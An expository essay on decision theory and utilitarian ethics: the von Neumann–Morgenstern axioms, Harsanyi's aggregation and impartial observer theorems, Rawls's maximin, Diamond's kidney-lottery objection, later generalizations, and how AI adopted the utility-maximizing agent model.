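# Rational choice, utilitarian ethics and machines that maximize utility

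## Preferences, expected utility and utilitarianism

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. In the standard version, expected utility theory, every possible outcome has a number called its utility. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the option leads to that outcome. According to this theory, a rational agent picks an option with the highest expected utility.

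Utilitarianism is a moral theory of which Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, gave a classic statement in 1789. In its usual modern form, an act is right if no other available act would increase everyone's total well-being more. Well-being means how good a life or an outcome is for a person.

Accepting the theory of rational choice does not by itself bring someone close to utilitarianism, and a machine built to maximize utility is not necessarily a utilitarian machine. Both theories involve adding up numbers called utilities and choosing the option with the highest total, but the numbers come from different sources.

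### Gambles and the four axioms

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli put utility into the theory of gambling in 1738. He noticed that money is a poor guide to what a bet is worth. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* recounts, a ticket costs 9,000 ducats and offers an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man may sensibly buy it and a pauper may not, though the odds and the prizes are the same for both. Bernoulli's explanation was that each further ducat matters less to someone who already has many. But he simply assumed that people should weigh gambles by expected utility. Two centuries later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived that rule from conditions on preference. (Frank Ramsey had sketched a stronger result in 1926, with little influence on economists.)

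The theorem starts from a preference ordering, which is one agent's ranking of options. A ≾ B means that the agent ranks B at least as high as A, A ≺ B means that she prefers B, and A ~ B means that she is indifferent. The options include gambles, which the literature calls lotteries. The lottery {pA, (1−p)B} yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Any risky option counts as a lottery, such as betting on roulette or taking a train that may run late, provided the agent knows the probabilities or is willing to act as if she did. The theorem assumes four axioms.

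| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | A ≾ B or B ≾ A |
| Transitivity | Whoever ranks C at least as high as B, and B at least as high as A, ranks C at least as high as A | If A ≾ B and B ≾ C, then A ≾ C |
| Continuity | However good or bad an outcome is, other stakes can outweigh a small enough probability of it | If A ≺ B ≺ C, then {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B for some p strictly between 0 and 1 |
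| Independence | Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers | A ≾ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≾ {pB, (1−p)C}, for every C and every p above 0 |

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump argument. Suppose an agent ranks B at least as high as A, and C at least as high as B, yet prefers A to C. She starts with A, swaps it for B, swaps B for C, and then pays a small sum to get A back. She has lost money and is back where she started, so the same exchanges can be repeated.

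Continuity looks wrong to many people at first, because they think no chance of death is worth taking for £10. The philosopher Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note, accepting a tiny chance that a car will kill them.

Independence implies that if you prefer tea to coffee, you should prefer a coin toss between tea and water to a coin toss between coffee and water, since the water is common to both. The words "exactly when" in the table make the condition hold in both directions. Stefánsson, like many writers, gives only one direction, that if A ≾ B, then the mixtures rank the same way. Taken literally, that is slightly too weak. An agent who prefers B to A but is indifferent between B and every genuine mixture of the two satisfies the one-way condition, yet no expected utility function fits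 her preferences.

Stefánsson also lists a condition that most accounts leave implicit, the reduction of compound lotteries. It requires that only the final probabilities matter, not how they arise. A prize for tossing three heads in a row is worth the same as that prize for drawing the one yellow ball from an urn with seven white ones, because the chance is one in eight in both cases. To satisfy the condition, someone who enjoys suspense for its own sake has to count the suspense as part of the outcome.

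Most objections are to completeness and independence. Some philosophers object to completeness because they think some goods cannot be compared, and others object to independence because they think it can be reasonable to value certainty for its own sake.

### What the theorem proves

Take a finite set of outcomes and all the gambles that one can build from them. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is that an agent's preferences over these gambles satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that

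A ≾ B exactly when EU(A) ≤ EU(B),

where EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ) for a gamble L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The number u(O) is the outcome's VNM utility for that agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* has a convenient example with three holidays. You like Cardiff best, Bangkok second and Amsterdam least. Set u(Cardiff) = 1 and u(Amsterdam) = 0. To place Bangkok, imagine a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds. With Cardiff almost certain you would take the gamble over Bangkok, and with Amsterdam almost certain you would take Bangkok. Continuity guarantees a point between at which you are indifferent. Say it comes when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Then

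u(Bangkok) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.75.

Your answer about one gamble now determines your preferences between others. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam, and another gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and a 60% chance of Amsterdam. The first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and the second 0.4, so you should prefer the second. The axioms lead to the same conclusion. Independence lets you replace Bangkok in the first gamble with a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam, which you rank equal to it. Reduction then simplifies the first gamble to a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, which is worse than the second gamble's 40% chance of Cardiff. The general proof likewise turns every gamble into one between the best and worst outcomes and compares the chances of the best.

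The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5, Bangkok must get 4, which is three quarters of the way up. The new function is u′ = 4u + 1, and any function of the form au + b, where a is positive, represents the same preferences. Temperature scales are related in the same way. Cardiff's number is five times Amsterdam's on the new scale, but this ratio has no meaning, because Amsterdam's number is 0 on the old scale. The ratio between differences stays the same, so on both scales the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

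Those ratios contain information that a bare ranking lacks. The encyclopedia's entry on expected utility illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. The walker likes being dry and unencumbered best, being dry with an umbrella second, and being wet least. If the utilities of these outcomes are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, but they represent different preferences, because expected utility is higher with the umbrella in the first case and without it in the second.

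Economists often say that an agent "can be represented as" maximizing expected utility. The wording is deliberate because, as Stefánsson explains, utility is a numerical description of the agent's preferences and need not match anything she would recognise in herself. Cardiff has a higher utility because you prefer it, not the other way round. The theorem does not specify what produced the preference (habit, pleasure, a sense of duty) or whether it is a good one to have. The preferences need not be selfish either, since a parent who would die to save a child can satisfy all four axioms just as a miser can.

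The theorem also doesn't show that u is the true measure of how much the agent cares. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in 1951, in a passage that the philosopher Broome quotes in *Lessons from economics*. If we square the utilities, so that Bangkok gets 0.5625 instead of 0.75, and describe the agent as maximizing the expected square root of the new numbers, every choice stays the same. VNM utility is the scale that makes the rule for gambles simplest, and Arrow could find no special ethical significance in that.

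### Three meanings of "utility"

Broome (1991) remarks in *Utility* that "utility" means usefulness in ordinary English. Bentham narrowed this meaning in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, where he defined utility as "that property in any object, whereby it tends to produce benefit" and treated benefit, pleasure, good and happiness as the same thing. So for Bentham an act or a law has utility because of its effect on people's happiness. Later writers used "utility" for the happiness itself. Bentham came to regret the term, complaining in a note of 1822 that it does not point to pleasure and pain as clearly as "happiness" does, and that this had hindered acceptance of his principle.

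In economics the word "utility" acquired a second meaning, the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. On this definition, people's preferences trivially maximize their utility, whatever they prefer. But economists also kept using the first meaning when they judged policies by adding up "utilities". Broome thinks this double use has encouraged them to assume that whatever a person prefers is better for that person, a substantial claim that is often false. He advises philosophers to write "well-being" or "good" when they mean a person's good.

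Computing added a third meaning of utility, an objective that somebody programs into a machine. The economist Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, counts value functions, objective functions, reward functions and loss functions among its equivalents (with the sign reversed for losses, which are minimized). In reinforcement learning, for example, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores what happens at each step, and a discount factor, which gives later rewards less weight. The system then tries to learn a way of acting that maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

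Economists begin with choices and construct a function that fits them, while engineers write the function first and hope that suitable choices will follow. Whether the trained system's behaviour fits the function is then an open factual question. A programmed objective may also have little to do with anyone's well-being or considered preferences. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of social media algorithms that maximize clicks. The number of clicks is "utility" in the computing sense, even if the users are miserable.

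### The parts of utilitarianism

The philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, divides textbook utilitarianism into three separate claims. The first is an account of well-being, which classical utilitarians take to be pleasure and the absence of pain. The second, summation, is that the overall goodness of an outcome is the total of the well-being in it. The third, maximizing, is that one ought to bring about the best outcome available. A person can accept any of these claims without the others. For example, one might sum and maximize the satisfaction of desires instead of pleasure, maximize a total that gives extra weight to the worst off, or accept the utilitarian ranking of outcomes but hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome.

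Maximizing is the part of utilitarianism that resembles expected utility theory, since both require an agent to choose the option ranked highest. The resemblance is limited because facts about how well people's lives go determine the utilitarian's ranking, while the ranking in decision theory is whatever the agent happens to prefer, so long as those preferences are consistent. The axioms of expected utility theory therefore contain no counterpart to utilitarianism's account of well-being. *Preferences and Utility*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, states that rationality places no conditions on what the utility function looks like.

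Summation has no counterpart either, though on paper it seems to. Set the expected utility formula beside the utilitarian one:

EU = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

The terms in the first line represent possible outcomes, only one of which will happen, and a single agent ranks them all. In the second line, each w is the well-being of a different person, and all of these people exist at once. Independence supports adding the terms in the first line, but the four axioms don't address adding well-being across people, because they concern only one agent's preferences.

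A utilitarian cannot add up welfare across people using VNM utilities alone. Suppose Ann and Ben both have the holiday preferences described above. One plan sends Ann to Cardiff and Ben to Amsterdam, and the other sends Ann to Amsterdam and Ben to Bangkok. With both people on the scale from 0 to 1, the first plan totals 1 and the second 0.75. Now put Ben on the scale from 1 to 5, which represents his preferences just as well. The first plan totals 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 4 = 4. The second plan now ranks higher, although neither person's preferences have changed. Ann may love Cardiff while Ben merely dislikes it less than the other cities, and their preferences would still be identical. To add across people, a utilitarian also needs interpersonal comparisons, statements that one person gains more than another, which the theorem does not provide.

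Bentham built this step into his definition of the interest of the community as ["the sum of the interests of the several members"]. Greaves finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify summing in particular, and notes that John Stuart Mill, his most famous successor, did not even make the claim explicitly. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi tried to supply the missing argument with a theorem that starts from expected utility theory but also needs a premise about how what is better for individuals relates to what is better overall.

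A utilitarian who is unsure what her acts will lead to, and who ranks them by expected total well-being, satisfies all four axioms, with total well-being as her utility function u. But satisfying the axioms does not make an agent a utilitarian, since most expected utility maximizers do not care about total well-being.

### How computing took over the rational agent

When artificial intelligence became a field in the 1940s and 1950s, researchers needed a working definition of intelligence. Some wanted to imitate human thought, but according to Russell, the definition that prevailed came from philosophy and economics. It holds that a machine is more intelligent the better its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Russell traces this idea from Aristotle, who held that people deliberate about means and take the end as given, through Bernoulli to von Neumann and Morgenstern. In what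 he calls the standard model, people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. Control theorists who minimize a cost function and statisticians who minimize expected loss work in the same way.

Textbooks adopted the axioms along with the idea. In the 2023 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, Poole and Mackworth define an agent as rational if it obeys six axioms. Completeness, transitivity and continuity keep their usual names, while independence is called "substitutability" and the reduction of compound lotteries "decomposability". The sixth, monotonicity, is a preference for a larger chance of the better outcome. They defend completeness with an argument that suits machines well: an agent has to do something, and in acting it at least implicitly prefers one outcome to another. They add that anyone who rejects the axioms' consequences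 must give up at least one axiom.

In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientists Parkes and Wellman (2015) described their field's ambition as constructing "a synthetic homo economicus", the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. The slides for *CS143*, an artificial intelligence course at Drake University in spring 2026, still define a rational agent as one that selects the action with the highest expected performance measure, given what it has perceived so far. Using a robot vacuum cleaner as an example, the slides recommend scoring it on how clean the room is instead of how much cleaning it does. The designer has to choose the measure, and the definition of rationality does not specify which one to use.

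Russell thinks borrowing the definition was a mistake in one respect. It is reasonable for human beings, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but machines have no such entitlement. He wants machines to pursue our objectives while remaining uncertain about what those objectives are. If a machine has a single user, this involves only one person's preferences. If its actions affect several people, the designer needs a rule for combining their interests, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not contain. Russell lists how a machine should decide in such cases as an open problem.

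## The argument that rational choice leads to utilitarianism

John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* begins by recounting how economists had largely given up adding different people's utilities. Critics in the school of Vilfredo Pareto had discredited the older view that social welfare is a sum of utilities that anyone can measure and compare by intuition. The economist Abram Bergson had instead recommended a "social welfare function" that could take any mathematical form, depending on the values of whoever wrote it down. Harsanyi argued that the choice of form is much more limited. If someone's moral ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and she always favours a gamble that is better for some people and worse for nobody, she has to rank gambles by adding up people's utilities.

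Harsanyi gave three arguments that rational choice leads to utilitarianism. The first is his impartial observer theorem of 1953, and the second is his aggregation theorem of 1955. The third doesn't use probabilities and comes from the economist Marcus Fleming. Harsanyi developed all three most fully in a 1977 book, where he insisted that a critic has to defeat every one of them. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) consider Harsanyi's work a strong candidate for the most important contribution to ethical theory of the last century, and suspect that ethicists neglected it because of the mathematics.

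### The aggregation theorem

Take a fixed group of people and a set of outcomes, each of which settles how things go for everyone. Now rank all the gambles over these outcomes several times: once for each person, by how good the gambles are for that person, and once overall. (Harsanyi himself wrote of individual and social preferences, but the mathematics is the same.) The theorem has three premises:

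- Each person's ranking satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking satisfies them too.
- Ex ante Pareto holds: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

"Ex ante" means that the principle concerns people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Harsanyi valued the principle as a statement of individualism because it gives no weight to any interests of a state beyond those of its members.

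Given these premises, the overall ranking orders gambles by the expected value of

V = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ,

where u₁ to uₙ are the VNM utilities of the n people and a₁ to aₙ are positive weights. The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose two gambles give every person the same expected utility. Then they are equally good for everyone, and by ex ante Pareto they are equally good overall. So the overall value of a gamble depends only on the list of individual expected utilities, and we can write it as W(U₁, …, Uₙ).
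2. Toss a coin to decide between gamble L and gamble M. Each person's expected utility from the toss lies halfway between what L gives her and what M gives her. Because the overall ranking also obeys expected utility theory, the overall value of the toss lies halfway between the overall values of L and M. The same holds for a coin with any bias.
3. So W never bends. If its graph curved anywhere, the value at some halfway point would lie above or below the average of the values at the two ends. For two people the graph is a flat, tilted plane, and in general W is a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities plus a constant that makes no difference to any comparison.
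4. Raising one person's expected utility while leaving everyone else's alone is an improvement, by ex ante Pareto. So each weight is positive.

An example makes it easier to see where the addition comes from. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use fruit, but the holidays of the previous section will do. Ann and Ben each put Cardiff at 1, Bangkok at 0.75 and Amsterdam at 0. Compare two ways of using a coin:

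| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Both go to Cardiff | Both go to Amsterdam |
| Apart | Ann goes to Cardiff, Ben to Amsterdam | Ann goes to Amsterdam, Ben to Cardiff |

Ann and Ben each have an even chance of going to Cardiff with either toss, so the two tosses are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall. Let the overall value be 0 when both go to Amsterdam, a when only Ann goes to Cardiff, and b when only Ben does. Then half the value of both going to Cardiff equals half of a plus half of b, so both going to Cardiff is worth a + b. If Ann is certain to go to Amsterdam, sending Ben to Bangkok is as good as giving him a 75% chance of Cardiff, so it is worth 0.75b. By similar reasoning, sending Ann to Cardiff and Ben to Bangkok is worth a + 0.75b, the weighted sum of their utilities.

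In the table, Ann and Ben are certain to end up equally well off under "Together" and unequally well off under "Apart". Anyone who prefers "Together" for that reason escapes the conclusion but must reject ex ante Pareto. Many prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, also reject it, for different reasons.

Harsanyi's own proof assumed that any fate for Ann could be combined with any fate for Ben, but he didn't state this assumption until 1992, after the philosopher Michael Resnik had pointed it out. The theorem holds without the assumption, and a short note, *More on Harsanyi's Utilitarian Cardinal Welfare Theorem*, gives one proof of this using a separating hyperplane. But the weights may then not be unique. If Ann and Ben have the same tastes and always travel together, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce the same overall ranking as equal weights.

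### From weights to equal weights

Utilitarians count everyone equally, but the three premises don't require that. An overall ranking that gives Ann nine times Ben's weight satisfies all of them. Simply stipulating equal weights wouldn't solve this, because each person's scale is arbitrary. Moving Ben to the scale of 1 to 5 would cut his weight to a quarter of what it was without changing the overall ranking.

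Gustafsson and Kowalczyk close the gap with two additions. One is that levels of well-being are comparable between people, so that it makes sense to say that Ann is as well off as Ben. The other is a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Choose the scales for Ann and Ben so that the overall value is a plain sum, and let x and y be any two levels of well-being. Swapping the levels makes no difference, so

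u_Ann(x) + u_Ben(y) = u_Ann(y) + u_Ben(x).

Rearranging gives u_Ben(y) − u_Ann(y) = u_Ben(x) − u_Ann(x). The two functions therefore differ by the same amount at every level of well-being, and this constant cancels in every comparison. The overall ranking is then determined by applying the same function to each person's well-being and adding the results.

Suppose that a middling life for certain is as good for Ann as a 75% chance of an excellent life and a 25% chance of a poor one, while for Ben it is as good as a 50% chance of each. Ann's utility for the middling life is then three quarters of the way up from poor to excellent and Ben's is halfway, so no constant turns one function into the other. The premises and impartiality together therefore imply that everyone's good involves the same attitude to risk, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves find incredible.

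The economist Amartya Sen began a separate dispute over whether the common function measures well-being. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) take Harsanyi's side in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, but they still derive a weighted sum. They think this already goes a long way towards utilitarianism proper.

### Choosing without knowing who one is

The impartial observer theorem reaches a sum by another route. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a man who says that he prefers capitalism because he is a wealthy capitalist, whereas under socialism he would be a minor official. Nobody would call that a moral judgment. It would be one, Harsanyi thinks, if the man chose between the two systems without knowing his place in either. To make the idea exact, he gives the chooser the same probability, 1/n, of taking the place of each of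 the n members of society, and assumes that the chooser maximizes expected utility. The value of a society to this observer is then

(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ),

which is the average utility of its members. While the number of people is fixed, the average and the total rank societies in the same order.

The observer must imagine having each person's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi's example is a student dormitory whose managers are considering a diet rich in fish. To judge whether the policy is fair, one must ask how much the students like fish, not how much one likes it oneself. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this requirement the principle of acceptance. It means that the observer ranks gambles for "myself as Ann" exactly as Ann ranks them for herself, so the observer's utilities for Ann's life are Ann's VNM utilities on a new scale. The observer must still decide how being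 Ann in Cardiff compares with being Ben in Cardiff, and those comparisons determine the weights. Harsanyi thought such comparisons were possible in principle because he believed that the same psychological laws govern everyone's preferences.

The observer maximizes average utility, not average income, and so has a reason to favour redistribution if a given sum of money matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, as Bernoulli supposed. But the observer does not care how utility itself is spread. Suppose three people have utilities of 10, 10 and 1 in one society, and 5, 5 and 4 in another. The observer picks the first society, because its average is 7 and the other's is about 4.7, even though one person in it has a utility of only 1.

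### Why Rawls reached maximin

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls began from a similar thought experiment but would have picked the other society. He asked what principles people would agree on in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their social position, talents and particular interests. Harsanyi had used the same device before 1957, when Rawls published his first paper on it. But Rawls's parties follow the maximin rule, judging each option by its worst possible result. Applied to institutions, this rule gives his difference principle, that a society should be judged by how its worst-off members fare.

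Rawls recommended maximin only for some choices. He thought it reasonable in the original position because the parties have no basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the other options could leave them with lives they could hardly accept. He conceded that equal probabilities would be sensible if the parties used probabilities at all, but he objected to using any probability that does not rest on evidence. He also thought the parties could more easily justify a choice made by maximin to their descendants. Finally, he held that VNM utilities reflect people's taste for gambling, and that this taste should have no place in a theory of justice.

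Harsanyi answered with a case from ordinary life. Someone in New York is offered a tedious, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago, but she must fly to take the Chicago job. The worst result of staying is a poor job, and the worst result of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, she should stay, however safe the plane and however good the job. By the same rule, no one could ever cross a street. Formally, maximin violates the continuity axiom.

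Harsanyi also objected to the difference principle itself, using an example in which two patients have pneumonia and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient. Utilitarians would give it to the otherwise healthy patient, who would recover, and Harsanyi thinks this is also the common-sense choice. Rawls replied in 1974 that his principle applies to the basic institutions of a society and not to a doctor's choice between patients. This reply addresses the example better than the broader objection, because institutions also face choices in which a tiny gain for the worst off would mean large losses for others.

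Harsanyi argued that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Someone who chooses between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses is in effect judging whether the candidate's chances are above or below one half. Likewise, according to Harsanyi, a person who follows maximin acts as if the worst case were nearly certain. This is not quite right as a general claim. A follower of maximin would take a sure dollar over either bet. Unless one dollar is worth at least half as much to her as a hundred, no single probability accounts for both choices, so she is breaking the axioms. Harsanyi's description fits better in the original position, because every society has a worst-off place and maximin amounts to being certain of landing in it. He could see no justification for such certainty. He also turned the point about descendants against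 maximin, arguing that the descendants of everyone outside the worst-off place could complain that their ancestor had voted away their interests.

Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about whether rationality requires acting on probabilities for which there is no evidence. If it does, as the axioms imply, the veil of ignorance leads to average utility. Otherwise the veil alone does not settle the matter, and Rawls needs his further claims about how little the parties care for gains above the minimum and how bad the alternatives might be.

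### One indivisible good and two equal claims

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a comment on Harsanyi's paper, the economist Peter Diamond argued against the premise that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. Suppose a government has one indivisible good, such as a kidney, and Ann and Ben have equal claims to it. The government can give the kidney to Ann or toss a coin. If receiving the kidney has a utility of 1 and going without has a utility of 0, giving it to Ann produces a sum of 1 + 0 = 1, and tossing a coin produces an expected sum of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Harsanyi's theory therefore ranks the two options equally, but the coin toss seems fairer because it gives Ben a chance.

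The problem comes from independence. Giving the kidney to Ann and giving it to Ben are equally good overall, so independence requires them to remain equally good when each is mixed, half and half, with giving it to Ann. The first mixture is the outright gift to Ann and the second is the coin toss, so the gift and the toss must be equally good. Ex ante Pareto does not apply, since the gift is better for Ann and the toss is better for Ben.

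The same intuition appears in a legal case. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that the victims should have been chosen by lot. Some of the judge's reasons, such as preventing favouritism, concern the consequences of a practice, which a utilitarian can count. Diamond's example excludes such consequences, so the only reason left for drawing lots is the fairness of the chance itself.

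Harsanyi denied that lotteries have this value. He thought society's choices should be at least as rational as those of its members, and so should also satisfy independence. He added that even if chances did matter, "the great biological lottery produced by nature" already provides them, so a bureaucratic lottery would be unnecessary. If fairness called for artificial lotteries, it might also call for reshuffling people's genes at random, which almost nobody would consider an improvement. Moreover, once Ann has won the kidney in a coin toss, the situation looks the same as when the government considered giving it to her directly, so the original reason for tossing the coin seems to require tossing it again after every toss.

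Epstein and Segal answer that the past matters. After Ann has won a fair toss, Ben has had his chance and no longer has an equal claim. The same goes for genes, since a second lottery adds nothing if nature's was already fair. They also show that a preference for fair chances can have a definite mathematical form. They keep expected utility theory for individuals and a strong version of ex ante Pareto, but replace independence in the overall ranking with two other conditions. One is a weaker relative of independence: if two gambles are equally good, mixing them one third to two thirds must be as good as mixing them two thirds to one third (and likewise for other proportions). The other contradicts independence: if two gambles are equally good overall but people disagree about which is better for them, an even mixture must be better than either gamble, whereas independence would make it exactly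 as good. The overall value is then a quadratic function of individual expected utilities. One example for two people is

W = ½(U₁² + U₂²) + 2U₁U₂.

The gift to Ann scores 0.5 and the toss 0.75.

A drawback of this approach is that society must keep track of chances that people had and lost. Epstein and Segal give an example in which two people share one unit of health and two units of money, and the overall value is the product of their utilities, U₁ × U₂. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2 and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 5 + 2 = 7 and the product is 49. After the toss, the winner is due 12 and the loser 2, a product of 24. Giving both units of money to the loser would raise the product to 10 × 3 = 30, so a society that recalculated at this point would break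 its own plan. To keep to the plan, it has to reweight the two people's utilities to reflect the toss. Under expected utility theory this problem doesn't arise, because what might have happened has no bearing on what is best now.

Another reply keeps all of Harsanyi's premises and describes the outcomes more fully. "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney because an official gave it to her" are different outcomes, and in the second Ben is treated unfairly. If that harm has a utility of −0.2, giving Ann the kidney directly has a total utility of 0.8, while the toss has a total of 1. Independence no longer implies that the two options are equally good, so Diamond's judgment is compatible with expected utility theory.

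This works only if the unfairness is bad for Ben himself, even if he never learns of it. If it were instead bad overall but bad for no one, a fair toss would be better overall than a decision by an official whose whims are just as likely to favour Ann as Ben. That would violate ex ante Pareto, because both procedures give each person an even chance, so each person's prospects are equally good under both.

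The fuller descriptions also cause trouble for the theorem. Expected utility theory ranks every gamble that one can build from the outcomes, including one that is certain to yield "Ann gets the kidney after a toss that Ben had an even chance of winning". But if Ann is certain to get the kidney, Ben had no such chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk defend free recombination of fates by noting that ethics may consider situations that are merely logically possible, but this gamble is logically impossible. More generally, if a theorist may redescribe the outcomes whenever a judgment conflicts with an axiom, no judgment can conflict with the axioms, and they stop supporting any particular conclusion. A theorist who redescribes the outcomes to include fairness therefore needs an independent reason to count fairness, but not every difference, as part of the outcome.

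### What survives when the axioms are weaker

Harsanyi's third argument involves no gambles, so Diamond's example does not apply to it. Its main premise is separability, the principle that if two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, everyone else's situation is irrelevant to which outcome is better. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the construction with three people, Ann, Ben and Cat. They take a small improvement for Ann as the unit and mark off successive improvements for Ben and for Cat, each exactly as valuable overall as Ann's unit. They then use Ben's first improvement to mark off further units for Ann. By separability, exchanging one person's unit for another's makes the outcome neither better nor worse, whatever the third person has. Any distribution is therefore as good as one in which Ann holds all the units, and the better of two distributions is the one with more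 units in total. The argument also needs complete and transitive rankings and some continuity conditions. Because the units come from judgments of overall value, the sum could just as well be prioritarian as utilitarian.

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, keep the gambles and drop the expected utility axioms. They start from a single ranking of prospects, which encodes what is better for a person and also how one person's prospects compare with another's. It may violate completeness, continuity and independence. They then impose three conditions on the overall ranking:

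- Anteriority: if each person faces the same prospect under two gambles, the gambles are equally good overall.
- Reduction to Prospects: if everyone faces the same prospect and all are certain to end up equally well off, the overall ranking agrees with the individual one.
- Two-Stage Anonymity: exchanging people's places makes no difference, even when the exchange happens in only one branch of a gamble.

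Given any individual ranking, these conditions determine exactly one overall ranking. It orders social gambles in the same way as the individual ranking orders the prospects they would give someone with an equal chance of being each person. This follows because, by Two-Stage Anonymity, a social gamble is as good as a lottery over all the ways of assigning people to its places. In that lottery everyone faces the same prospect, an equal chance of each place. By Anteriority, the lottery is as good as a gamble in which everyone faces that prospect but all share the same outcome. By Reduction to Prospects, the individual ranking determines how such gambles compare.

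So the part of Harsanyi's view that survives without expected utility theory is the equal chance of being anyone. Whether the overall ranking adds up utilities depends on the individual ranking. If the individual ranking obeys expected utility theory, the overall ranking goes by expected total utility, even without a separate assumption that it obeys the axioms. If the individual ranking leaves some prospects incomparable, so does the overall ranking. If the individual ranking depends only on the worst possibility, the result for outcomes without risk is Rawls's maximin rule, though Rawls rejected the equal probabilities on which this derivation relies. A companion theorem covers populations of different sizes by treating nonexistence as one more state a person may be in. It also requires that adding the same chance of nonexistence to two prospects never changes their order.

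These theorems do not help Diamond's case. The outright gift is equivalent to a coin toss in which Ann gets the kidney whichever side comes up. Exchanging Ann and Ben on tails only turns the gift into the fair toss. Two-Stage Anonymity implies that the two are equally good, so anyone who prefers the fair toss has to reject that condition as well as independence.

The theorems do make room for something that looks like concern for equality. One of the examples that McCarthy and colleagues give uses a cautious individual ranking, which squares the probability of getting at least a given level of well-being before adding up over the levels. Applied to four people, it gives these scores:

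| Outcome | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan | Total | Cautious score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.8125 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| D | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.3125 |

A utilitarian prefers B to A and D to C. The cautious ranking puts A above B but D above C. In both pairs, the options differ only in whether Ann and Ben get 1 each or 5 and 0. The cautious ranking violates separability because how it ranks those options depends on the situation of Cat and Dan, whom the choice does not affect. An egalitarian might explain the pattern by saying that A is perfectly equal, while C and D are both unequal. McCarthy and colleagues offer another explanation, that many judgments which look egalitarian may express people's attitudes to risk in their own lives.

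## The view that any moral theory can be written as maximization

Harsanyi's theorems are about which outcomes are better, not whether an agent ought always to bring about the better one. Consequentialists think she should. They hold that an act is right if no available act has a better outcome, and utilitarianism is the best-known version of this view. But most people believe in constraints, moral rules that forbid a kind of act even when it would produce the better outcome. Suppose Ben is about to murder five strangers, and Ann can stop him only by murdering Cat. Five murders are worse than one, yet many people think Ann must not murder Cat, often because they doubt that gains to some people can make up for a loss to another.

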